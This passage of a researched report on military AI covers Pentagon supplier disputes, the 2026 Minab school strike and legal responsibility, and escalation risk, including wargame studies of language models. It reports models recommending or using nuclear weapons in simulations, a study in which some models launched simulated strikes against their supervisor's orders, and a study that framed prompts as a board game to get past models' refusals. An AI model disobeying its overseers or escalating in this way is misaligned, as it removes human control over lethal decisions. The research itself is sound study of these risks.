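| Microsoft, 2025 | To keep providing certain services to one unit | Reportedly moved the data elsewhere |
| Anthropic, 2026 | To drop two restrictions | Switched to other models |

In all three cases the customer found another supplier. A single company's refusal can cause delay and draw public attention, but it can prevent a use of the technology only if competitors also refuse or cannot do the work.

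Anthropic's competitors agreed to work with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with several companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, the maker of Grok. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by the end of August all three companies' models were also available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal.

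These agreements contain some limits. OpenAI said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But in the wording it published, the weapons limit applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control, so it added little to existing rules. OpenAI also said it would run its own safety filters, which could give it a technical control that Anthropic lacked. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. *The Information* reported that under Google's agreement, the company's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google cannot veto lawful decisions.

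### Reducing the dependence

Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. Having several suppliers helps if one fails, falls behind or refuses, but it helps less if they all run on the same company's cloud or answer to the same foreign government. A backup also needs enough capacity. Reuters reported in April 2025 that fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine used the European satellite company Eutelsat, compared with about 50,000 for Starlink. A backup with 2% as many terminals can keep headquarters online but not drone crews.

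Armed forces need good integration as well as access to good models. One American official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems, where GenAI.mil could not run inside an inbox or let the official build agents, could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, protect an army if a supplier withholds its next version, because the army can retrain the copy it has. They add less protection against a sudden shutdown, since Anthropic could not shut down its installed models anyway. Developers also have almost no control over how open-weight models are used. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had adapted Meta's Llama model, although its licence prohibited military use.

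State-owned systems give a government the most control but are slow and expensive to build. The European Union signed a contract in December 2024 for IRIS², a network of about 290 satellites planned for around 2030. Private companies will build and run it, so governments using it would still depend on private firms, though these would be European.

Contract terms are the cheapest remedy. The notice period should be at least as long as it takes to replace the supplier. If replacement takes seven months, as it did with Claude, a contract with 30 days' notice leaves a gap of about six months. The contract can also require the supplier to disclose known refusals, and settle before an operation begins who decides in doubtful cases. A government could enforce such terms in court, but probably not in time to help a unit whose connection had just failed.

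## Who is responsible when an AI-assisted strike kills civilians?

A state is responsible for any strike in which its armed forces break the law of armed conflict, whether or not they used AI. Convicting an individual officer is much harder, because most war crimes require intent or at least recklessness. For example, the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children, but the evidence so far points to bad records and poor checking rather than a decision to attack a school.

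### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard navy compound and had once been part of it. Satellite images show a wall between the two by October 2016 and a football pitch in the school's grounds by August 2017. By 2018 the playground walls were pink and blue.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, staff at a school in Minab began closing it at about 11:00, after a teacher learned that Tehran was under attack. They phoned parents to collect their children, but American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck at about 11:22, before many parents arrived. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that two missiles hit the school, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says three hit the compound. Two medics and a father told Middle East Eye that a later missile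 killed children who had taken shelter after the first.

Minab's prosecutor gave a final count of 156 dead. Crust News lists them as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The three extra children may be the pupils whose remains searchers never found.

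Other totals are higher. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) cites Iranian state media reports of 168 dead, most of them children. Egypt Independent cites state media for 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people. The difference probably comes from confusing the number of children with the total in one of the reports. The toll of about 180 in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) may be based on the larger count.

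### Why the school was still on the target list

*The New York Times* reported in March that Central Command had taken the coordinates from a target database run by the Defense Intelligence Agency, where the entry for the school still described it as a building of the naval compound. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation of how that happened. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

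The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Congress's auditors had pointed out long-standing defects in 2020.

Planners reportedly used seven-year-old images, but the age of the images does not fully explain the mistake. Images from 2019 should have shown the wall and the football pitch, so a careful reviewer could have questioned the label even without newer ones. The school also had a website. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. That check might have caught this error.

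Commanders can also ask for target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command requested vetting. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command not to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

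### Did AI cause the mistake?

In March, most accounts blamed people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* drew partly on former military leaders, who said the compound was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades. Military lawyers review that list, and human reviewers normally recheck targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Much of this describes usual practice, so it is weak evidence of what staff did in this case. The Washington Post (2026), citing more than a dozen anonymous sources, also reported that an error on the target list was the probable cause.

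The Pentagon's own review reportedly gives AI a larger role. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that the unreleased review blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI, according to Crust News. "Overreliance" could mean that an analyst accepted a target in Maven without opening the file, that staff assumed the software had already checked it, or that commanders approved more targets than their staff could examine. Each failure has a different remedy, and the full review would have to establish which occurred.

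Both explanations can be true. Software can copy an outdated database entry onto a map, and an officer can then make a human error by trusting the map without checking it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a similar view from former officials, who say the systems largely worked as programmed but people may be unable to keep up with them.

To show that AI caused the deaths, investigators would need evidence that a staff without it would have noticed the error. Such a staff might have missed it too, because the same kind of failure happened 27 years before Minab, without modern AI. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had worked out the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch such errors still placed the embassy at its old site. An intelligence officer had questioned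 the target, but the warning did not stop the strike. AI may still have made the error at Minab more likely to go unnoticed by leaving staff more targets to review.

### The Pentagon's inquiry

President Trump said in March that Iran had hit the school, even though footage had shown a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have. On 11 March, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation was under way. In June Trump said, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty."

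The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. Egypt Independent reports that, according to lawmakers, the general submitted a first draft in April and Central Command has held it since. This weakens the inquiry's independence, because the command responsible for the strike controls the report. Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress in May that the investigation was nearly over.

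Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month CNN reported on a separate intelligence review, which is standard after such a strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes the review as delayed, while Crust News says the same reporting showed that nobody had ordered it. In October, Hegseth's advisers reportedly told staff that the main report would not be published until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. There was no sign of its release by early December.

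### The UN mission's findings

In September a UN fact-finding mission on Iran, made up of independent experts, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This standard can justify an arrest warrant but is well below the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a conviction. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission cannot bring criminal cases, though prosecutors elsewhere could use its evidence.

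The mission concluded that the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at. It called the school "clearly identifiable" and said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". It reached a similar finding about a strike on the city of Lamerd the same day, for which Central Command denies responsibility. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people.

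The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. Shalev said the mission had written to Washington three times without getting a reply.

Whether the Minab strike was "indiscriminate" is debatable. The term usually describes an attack not directed at a specific military objective, such as the shelling of a whole town. The planners apparently thought they were attacking such an objective but had misidentified the target. The mission's case is stronger if staff knew their records were unreliable and fired anyway, because they would then have accepted the risk of hitting civilians.

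Boothby (2026) asks in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* why Iran put a school next to a military compound. Iran had its own duty to keep civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible. Even if Iran neglected that duty, the United States still had to verify its target.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn could leave nobody responsible for what they do. In a 2007 article called *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender, and asked whom anyone could fairly blame. Combined, the two arguments run as follows:

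1. People are responsible for a harm only if they could sufficiently foresee and control it.
2. Neither the designer nor the commander can sufficiently foresee or control what a highly autonomous weapon will do.
3. So neither is responsible when it makes a terrible choice.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
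6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Most critics dispute the step from the second premise to the third. A commander may be unable to predict exactly what a weapon will do but still know that it is unpredictable. Releasing it near civilians is then reckless, and the commander is responsible for that decision, just as a person who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is responsible even without knowing which child it will bite. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that responsibility for an autonomous weapon is shared along the chain of command, because senior officers and officials decide the conditions under which others use it.

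Designers are responsible for what they knew and could have tested. If a company hides that its software confuses buses with troop carriers, it bears much of the blame. If it discloses the problem, more of the blame moves to the officials who bought the software and the commander who used it. Blame is harder to assign when a model keeps learning after delivery, but somebody still decided to let it learn during operations.

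Sparrow's argument still has some force when everyone acts reasonably. Suppose careful tests show that a weapon makes one serious error in 100,000 uses, a commander deploys it far from any town, and it still kills a passing family. Blaming the commander for those deaths would be unfair, but the same is true when a well-made conventional bomb fails and lands on a house. Anyone who accepts such accidents in ordinary war has to either give up the fifth premise or accept the state as the responsible party.

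The argument fits Minab poorly, because people approved the target and the missiles flew to their assigned coordinates. The Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia comes closer, though operators had chosen the gas station in advance. Minab better fits what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is difficult to blame any one of them.

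### What each kind of legal responsibility requires

| Kind | What must be shown | Obstacle at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Individual crime | A person took part in an unlawful attack with intent or, on a broader view, recklessness | Planners apparently believed the building was military |
| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime, and a superior with effective control knew or should have known but failed to prevent or punish it | There may be no underlying crime |
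| State responsibility | The state's forces or officials broke one of its international obligations | Few courts could hear the case |

Rona (2026) stresses in *The Iranian School Strike* that not every violation of the law of armed conflict is a war crime. An army breaks the law if it fails to take feasible precautions, even if it was only careless. To convict someone of attacking civilians, a prosecutor usually has to show that the person meant to attack them or, on the broader view, consciously accepted the risk. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the required intent or knowledge. An officer who honestly believed the school was a naval building could use that defence, even if the belief was careless.

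The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* is less ready to call Minab an honest mistake. It accepts that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that gross failures can be evidence of intent or recklessness. It considers the failures at Minab so obvious that the targeting staff could hardly deny they had at least accepted the risk. That conclusion seems premature because it depends on what each person knew, and an analyst who never saw the 2019 note did not consciously ignore it.

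Prosecutors would have less to prove under American military law. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026) quotes an analysis by Orenstein that recommends Article 92 of the military code, which punishes dereliction of duty. They would have to show that someone had a duty, such as keeping a database entry current, and culpably neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. This is the more realistic criminal route, although a junior analyst might be easier to convict than the officials who left the databases unconnected.

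Command responsibility rarely applies to honest mistakes because it depends on a crime by a subordinate. If no analyst or officer had the required state of mind, their commander had no crime to prevent or punish. A software error does not meet the requirement either, because a program is not a subordinate capable of committing a crime. A commander who personally orders a reckless attack can still be directly guilty.

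Under the law of state responsibility, a state is generally responsible if its conduct broke an obligation, even if no individual is proven guilty. The United States is responsible for the conduct of its soldiers and intelligence staff, including how they share information. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded in March that the preliminary findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". A state that proves it did everything feasible to verify a target has not broken the rule on precautions. The 2019 note would make that hard to prove here, because the government already had the information it needed.

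Iran would still have to find a court that could hear its case. Neither Iran nor the United States is a party to the Rome Statute. Iran could accept the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction, but that might also expose its own officials to prosecution. In 1989, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice under a friendship treaty, but the United States gave notice in 2018 that it was leaving that treaty. The families would also have difficulty suing in American courts, which generally do not hear claims for damages from combat.

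### How a mistake spreads over many people

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 target files are wrong and that each of four reviewers misses a wrong file 30% of the time. If they all use different evidence, the chance that all four miss it is

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%,

and on average only 0.16 of the 20 wrong files gets through. If all four rely on the same old database entry, they will tend to miss the same files, and as many as six could get through. The reviewers are no more careless in one case than in the other. Most of the danger comes from making everyone depend on a single record, which none of them may have had the power to change.

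A prosecutor who examined these reviewers individually might find four ordinary lapses and no crime. Something similar happened after an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 people. The military's investigation blamed human error and equipment failures, and commanders disciplined 16 people, but nobody faced criminal charges. The Pentagon did not punish anyone for the 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

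### Why Crootof wants institutions to answer

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argued in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that criminal law is a poor tool for addressing the harm these weapons cause. Criminal law judges whether a person did something morally wrong, but an autonomous weapon could shoot down an airliner or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof therefore wants states to be held responsible under rules modelled on tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause. She compares the situation to the Industrial Revolution, when factories and railways unintentionally injured many people and helped bring about modern tort law.

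Holding institutions responsible makes sense because they choose the database, the number of reviewers and the pace of strikes, all of which affect how likely errors are. Blaming only the last person to approve a target can hide those choices. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over.

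The Pentagon's decisions before and after Minab support the argument. ProPublica reports that in the year before the war, Trump officials derailed a plan to reduce civilian deaths. According to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the department's civilian-protection centre lost most of its employees and gave up a database of records. It was also building an AI assistant to speed up the work. Lawfare argues that the Minab inquiry should examine whether such cuts helped cause the attack. They may not have, since the database was out of date long before Hegseth took office, but a fully staffed centre might have noticed the school.

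An institution and individual officials can both be held responsible for the same strike. Critics worry that if the Pentagon is held responsible, every official can apologise on its behalf and keep their job. But a state can pay the victims' families while a court tries an officer who ignored a warning.

### Compensation without proof of intent

The United States already pays some victims without admitting that it broke the law. The amounts vary enormously:

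| Incident | Payment |
|---|---|
| Iranian airliner, 1988 | $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranians, or about $249,000 per victim |
| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead |
| Hospital in Kunduz, 2015 | About $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person wounded |

Payments for 156 deaths would total $936,000 at the Kunduz rate, less than the price of one Tomahawk missile, and about $39 million at the airliner rate. In 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for voluntary payments to civilians. At that limit, paying the larger sum would take 13 years. The governments of Iran and China could press for money, but most families of people killed in Afghanistan had nobody with comparable influence acting for them.

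In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof proposes that states should have to pay for the civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, even if the attack was lawful. Families would need to show that the state's forces caused the harm, but not that anyone intended it or was careless. Under that rule, whether the Minab families get paid would not depend on the dispute over AI's role.

The 1972 Space Liability Convention is a precedent for holding states liable regardless of fault. If a satellite falls on another country, the state that launched it must pay for the damage. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. But few states expected to pay often when they accepted that rule, and a rule covering every war would cost them far more.

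Compulsory payments could also give armies a financial reason to fix their systems. If paying for wrongful deaths costs an army $40 million a year and connecting its databases would prevent half of those deaths, it should be willing to spend up to $20 million a year on the connection. The incentive weakens if the payments come from a separate government fund instead of the army's own budget.

A more serious objection is that a state defending itself would have to pay for lawful strikes, while an aggressor might refuse. Governments might also hide more strikes to avoid claims, or treat payment as permission to kill. Limiting compulsory payment to mistaken attacks on civilian objects would partly answer the first objection by excluding civilians who die in a lawful attack on a military base. It would still cover an attack on a school that an army had wrongly listed as a naval building, and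 the families would not have to prove what anyone in the targeting cell had been thinking.

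## Does military AI make escalation more likely?

Military AI could make escalation more likely, but most of the evidence comes from simulations. No public evidence shows that AI has started a war or led to the use of nuclear weapons. Governments have often responded mildly to losing a drone, but they may send drones where they would not risk a crew.

Escalation can be vertical, when fighting becomes more intense, or horizontal, when it spreads to new places. AI could contribute to both accidental and inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation starts with something nobody intended, such as a misfire, while inadvertent escalation occurs when a deliberate act provokes a stronger reaction than expected (NDU Press, 2023).

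### How AI could make a crisis worse

Leaders need time to find out what happened, consult allies and contact the other side. An automatic weapon can respond to an attack within seconds, so the two sides may exchange fire several times before anyone tries diplomacy.

If both sides automate their responses, the two systems can also interact in ways that neither side tested. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions the fear of "flash wars". The name echoes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as trading programs reacted to one another. Suppose one country's software answers each attack with *a* times as much force and its opponent's software with *b* times as much. After *n* full exchanges, the level of force has changed by a factor of

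(*ab*)ⁿ.

If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 0.8, *ab* is 1.2, and 30 exchanges at ten seconds each multiply the force about 237 times in five minutes, though real forces would run out of weapons or targets long before that point. If the first country lowers *a* to 1.1, the same 30 exchanges reduce the force to about 2% of its starting level. The second country, whose own rule looks restrained, could not discover the danger by testing only its own software.

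False warnings are an older problem. Surprise attacks are rare, so most alarms, like most targeting alerts, will be false. Software might misclassify an exercise as preparations to invade. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts also worried that commanders might launch strikes on advice from AI assistants that had received wrong information.

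UNIDIR (2023) warns that armed drones may also lower the political threshold for using force by giving governments the impression that force carries less risk.

The last danger comes from equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, called this "entanglement" in a 2018 article. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect the launch of nuclear missiles but also help defend against conventional ones. China or Russia would therefore have a strong reason to attack them in a conventional war. Acton described three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear escalation:

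- **Misinterpreted warning.** The victim thinks the attack is preparation for a nuclear strike, though the attacker only wanted to win the conventional battle.
- **Crisis instability.** The victim fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces and feels pressure to use them first.
- **The damage-limitation window.** The victim fears losing the ability to limit the damage of a nuclear war, for instance by intercepting missiles, and acts while it still can.

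None of these requires AI. But targeting software that ranks satellites by their value to the enemy's conventional forces could put an early-warning satellite near the top unless someone had recorded its nuclear role. Entanglement may also increase as armed forces connect their networks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that integrating nuclear command, control and communications is one of the five lines of effort in the Pentagon's plan for connecting sensors and weapons.

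### An invented crisis

Arden and Belmar are two invented nuclear-armed states that dispute a strait.

1. **Monday.** Arden sends an uncrewed boat to watch the strait. The government had refused to send a crewed ship because it did not want to explain a lost crew to voters.
2. **Tuesday.** Belmar sinks the boat. Nobody dies, so Arden only protests. It then sends six armed uncrewed boats and sets them to return fire automatically.
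3. **Wednesday, 14:00.** A Belmar patrol ship fires a warning flare. Software on one of Arden's boats classifies the flare as a missile and shoots. Belmar's own uncrewed boats fire back. Within 40 seconds the two sides lose nine boats, and a missile kills five sailors on the patrol ship.
4. **14:15.** Arden's officers work out that their software misread the flare. Their foreign minister tries to call Belmar's.
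5. **14:25.** A decision-support system in Belmar lists ways to stop the remaining boats. Its first suggestion is to disable the satellite that relays their commands, and a general approves.
6. **14:30.** The satellite also carries messages to Arden's nuclear forces. Arden's leaders can't tell whether Belmar wants to stop a few boats or is preparing a nuclear strike. They order mobile missile launchers out of their bases, and Belmar's satellites photograph the launchers leaving.
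7. **14:40.** The foreign ministers finally speak.

Arden did show restraint on Tuesday, but that restraint also made it easy to send more boats. Software misread the flare, but a general approved the attack on the satellite, which was far more dangerous. The general could have been acting reasonably, given the information on the screen.

Several ordinary measures could have helped. Arden could have required an officer to approve return fire, at the risk of losing some boats. Belmar could have marked the satellite's nuclear role in its target database, as armies mark hospitals. Duty officers could have used a direct line to explain the flare at 14:15, ten minutes before the general's decision.

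### Language models as national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how five large language models behave when they make such decisions themselves. Each model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The games began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack, and each model played each scenario ten times. For each country, the model could choose from 27 kinds of action, including peace talks and nuclear attack.

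GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per game, or at most 0.21% of the hundreds of actions that the eight countries took. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, averaged about 20. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Some games also escalated suddenly, and the researchers found no pattern they could use to predict it. All five models tested are now long out of date.

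A year later, Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful scenario with a small model, Mistral 7B, and tested simple ways to reduce escalation. They ran ten games for each setting and scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. Minimizing the randomness of the model's output cut the average score by 48%. Prompting the model to consider de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions, though the games still became more hostile over time.

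Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that some escalation is easy to prevent, but they tested only one model and did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. A country that gave in to every threat could therefore have scored well. If fewer than 50 extra words can make a model less aggressive, a badly chosen sentence might make it more aggressive.

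### More recent models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers. The 21 games covered seven scenarios and lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the side whose choice was changed knew it was a mistake.

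In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had picked a lower level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other reduced its level of force only 25% of the time.

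Deadlines seemed to make escalation much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

The rules of the game probably explain some of the violence. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Escalation was therefore a good strategy for a model playing to win, but a real president would also have to consider the people killed and what would be left to govern.

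Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and the company Scale AI ran the largest test, reported in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). They gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country the model was advising. They asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and nuclear use itself in under 2%. Picking at random from the five options would have given 40% and 20%, respectively.

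The models' answers were not very stable. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices significantly for three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points.

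Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found a much larger effect from language. Nine models advised a nuclear power on whether to destroy an opponent that could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of scenario and language. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a further test that kept the prompt in English and the military situation the same, the model recommended a strike 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

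GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, with very different results:

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power through a long contest with another | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Win a strategy game against a country that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

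The figures are not directly comparable, because a game in Payne's study offered many chances to use nuclear weapons. Even so, the table shows that the rate of nuclear use depends heavily on the options, rules and instructions, so readers can infer little about a model from a single rate.

### What a game without stakes can show

A general in a wargame knows that nobody will die. A language model receives only text in both a wargame and a real crisis, so the difference between them may affect its decisions less. But a real request would be worded differently, and the wording affects the answer. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

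Most of these studies also let the model decide, whereas in practice a model would be more likely to advise a commander. As RAND (2020) points out, an AI could influence decisions about escalation without any connection to nuclear launchers. If a model recommended an unwise threat in 20% of crises, and commanders who would otherwise have held back accepted 5% of those recommendations, the model would cause an unwise threat in 1% of crises. The simulations roughly indicate how often a model would recommend such a threat, but not how often its advice would change a commander's decision.

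The simulations are therefore best at revealing faults. If a model's advice changes when an officer repeats a question or switches language, staff should not rely on a single answer. The simulations can't establish how often an AI adviser would cause a war. To find that out, researchers would need to give officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their decisions.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared language models with people in a war game, though the two played separately. In the fictional crisis near Taiwan, an autonomous weapon on the American side misfires and kills members of a Chinese maritime militia. First, 107 national security experts played in 21 teams, and then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on eight. The models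 were more willing to escalate in the first half of the game.

The models were also poor at imitating disagreement. Their simulated discussions kept what Lamparth and colleagues call "a farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A commander who replaced staff with these models would lose the objections that human colleagues might raise.

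### AI in nuclear command

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. These statements do not rule out using AI in warning systems, intelligence and planning. AI systems may also disobey orders. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of 12 newer models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

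Nuclear delivery vehicles could also be autonomous. RAND (2020) describes Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone designed to cross an ocean at perhaps 100 km/h after an American first strike. At that speed, a 6,000 km journey would take 60 hours. Because radio hardly penetrates seawater, leaders who agreed to a ceasefire on the first day might be unable to recall the drone.

### Experiments with people

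The main argument against the fear of escalation is that losing a machine provokes less anger than losing a crew. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested this on 28 people with military experience, divided into seven teams. An invented country had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response. For four teams the aircraft was a Predator drone, and for the other three it was an MC-12 whose four crew members had died.

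None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, but all three teams that had lost a crewed MC-12 did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams favouring strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew would have been 1 in 35. However, the sample is small, and the MC-12 costs about four times as much as the drone, so the difference in price may have influenced the teams. Lin-Greenberg's survey experiment with military officers also supported the result.

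The drone teams still responded to the loss. One planned to escort later drones with fighter jets and threatened to meet another attack with force. These steps would have put pilots at risk and made the next incident more dangerous. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that restraint may fade after repeated losses, especially for a country with few drones.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. The game suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because risking lives shows stronger commitment. Players also tried to show resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were, though in a real crisis an enemy could not easily see a software setting. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals,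 particularly signals of de-escalation. For example, a ship that turns away might be offering to end the confrontation or looking for a better firing position.

### What happened when states lost drones

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. The World (2022) argues that the incident did not start a wider war because the drone had no crew. President Trump said that it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard. The United States responded with a cyberattack.

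Even so, the United States came close to air strikes. Trump said he had stopped them ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that they might kill 150 people. With a different president or a lower estimate of deaths, the loss of a drone might have led to strikes.

Other cases also support Lin-Greenberg's argument, with complications:

| Loss | Response | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey shot down a Russian drone, October 2015 | Russia publicly ignored it | A drone is easier to disown |
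| Turkey shot down a Russian jet, November 2015 | Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria | Russia did not attack Turkey itself |
| North Korea shot down an American aircraft with 31 people aboard, 1969 | A large American military mobilisation | The United States did not strike North Korea |
| A rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, December 2019 | American air strikes on an Iranian-backed militia | Militias had been attacking American bases for months |

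The last case involved the same president as the Global Hawk incident and another confrontation with Iran and its allies. He responded with violence within two days of a single death, but had not done so after the loss of a $130 million drone. The crisis grew until an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, so drones can also be used to escalate.

Restraint after a loss may also encourage more risky missions. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports Lin-Greenberg's view that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense. The expected number of escalations is the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that each one escalates. If crewed aircraft would lead to ten incidents with a 5% chance each, that number is 0.5. If drones would lead to 30 incidents with a 2% chance each, it is 0.6, so escalation would be slightly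 more common even though each incident would be safer. Nobody has good enough data to say which effect is larger in practice.

### Can better information prevent mistakes?

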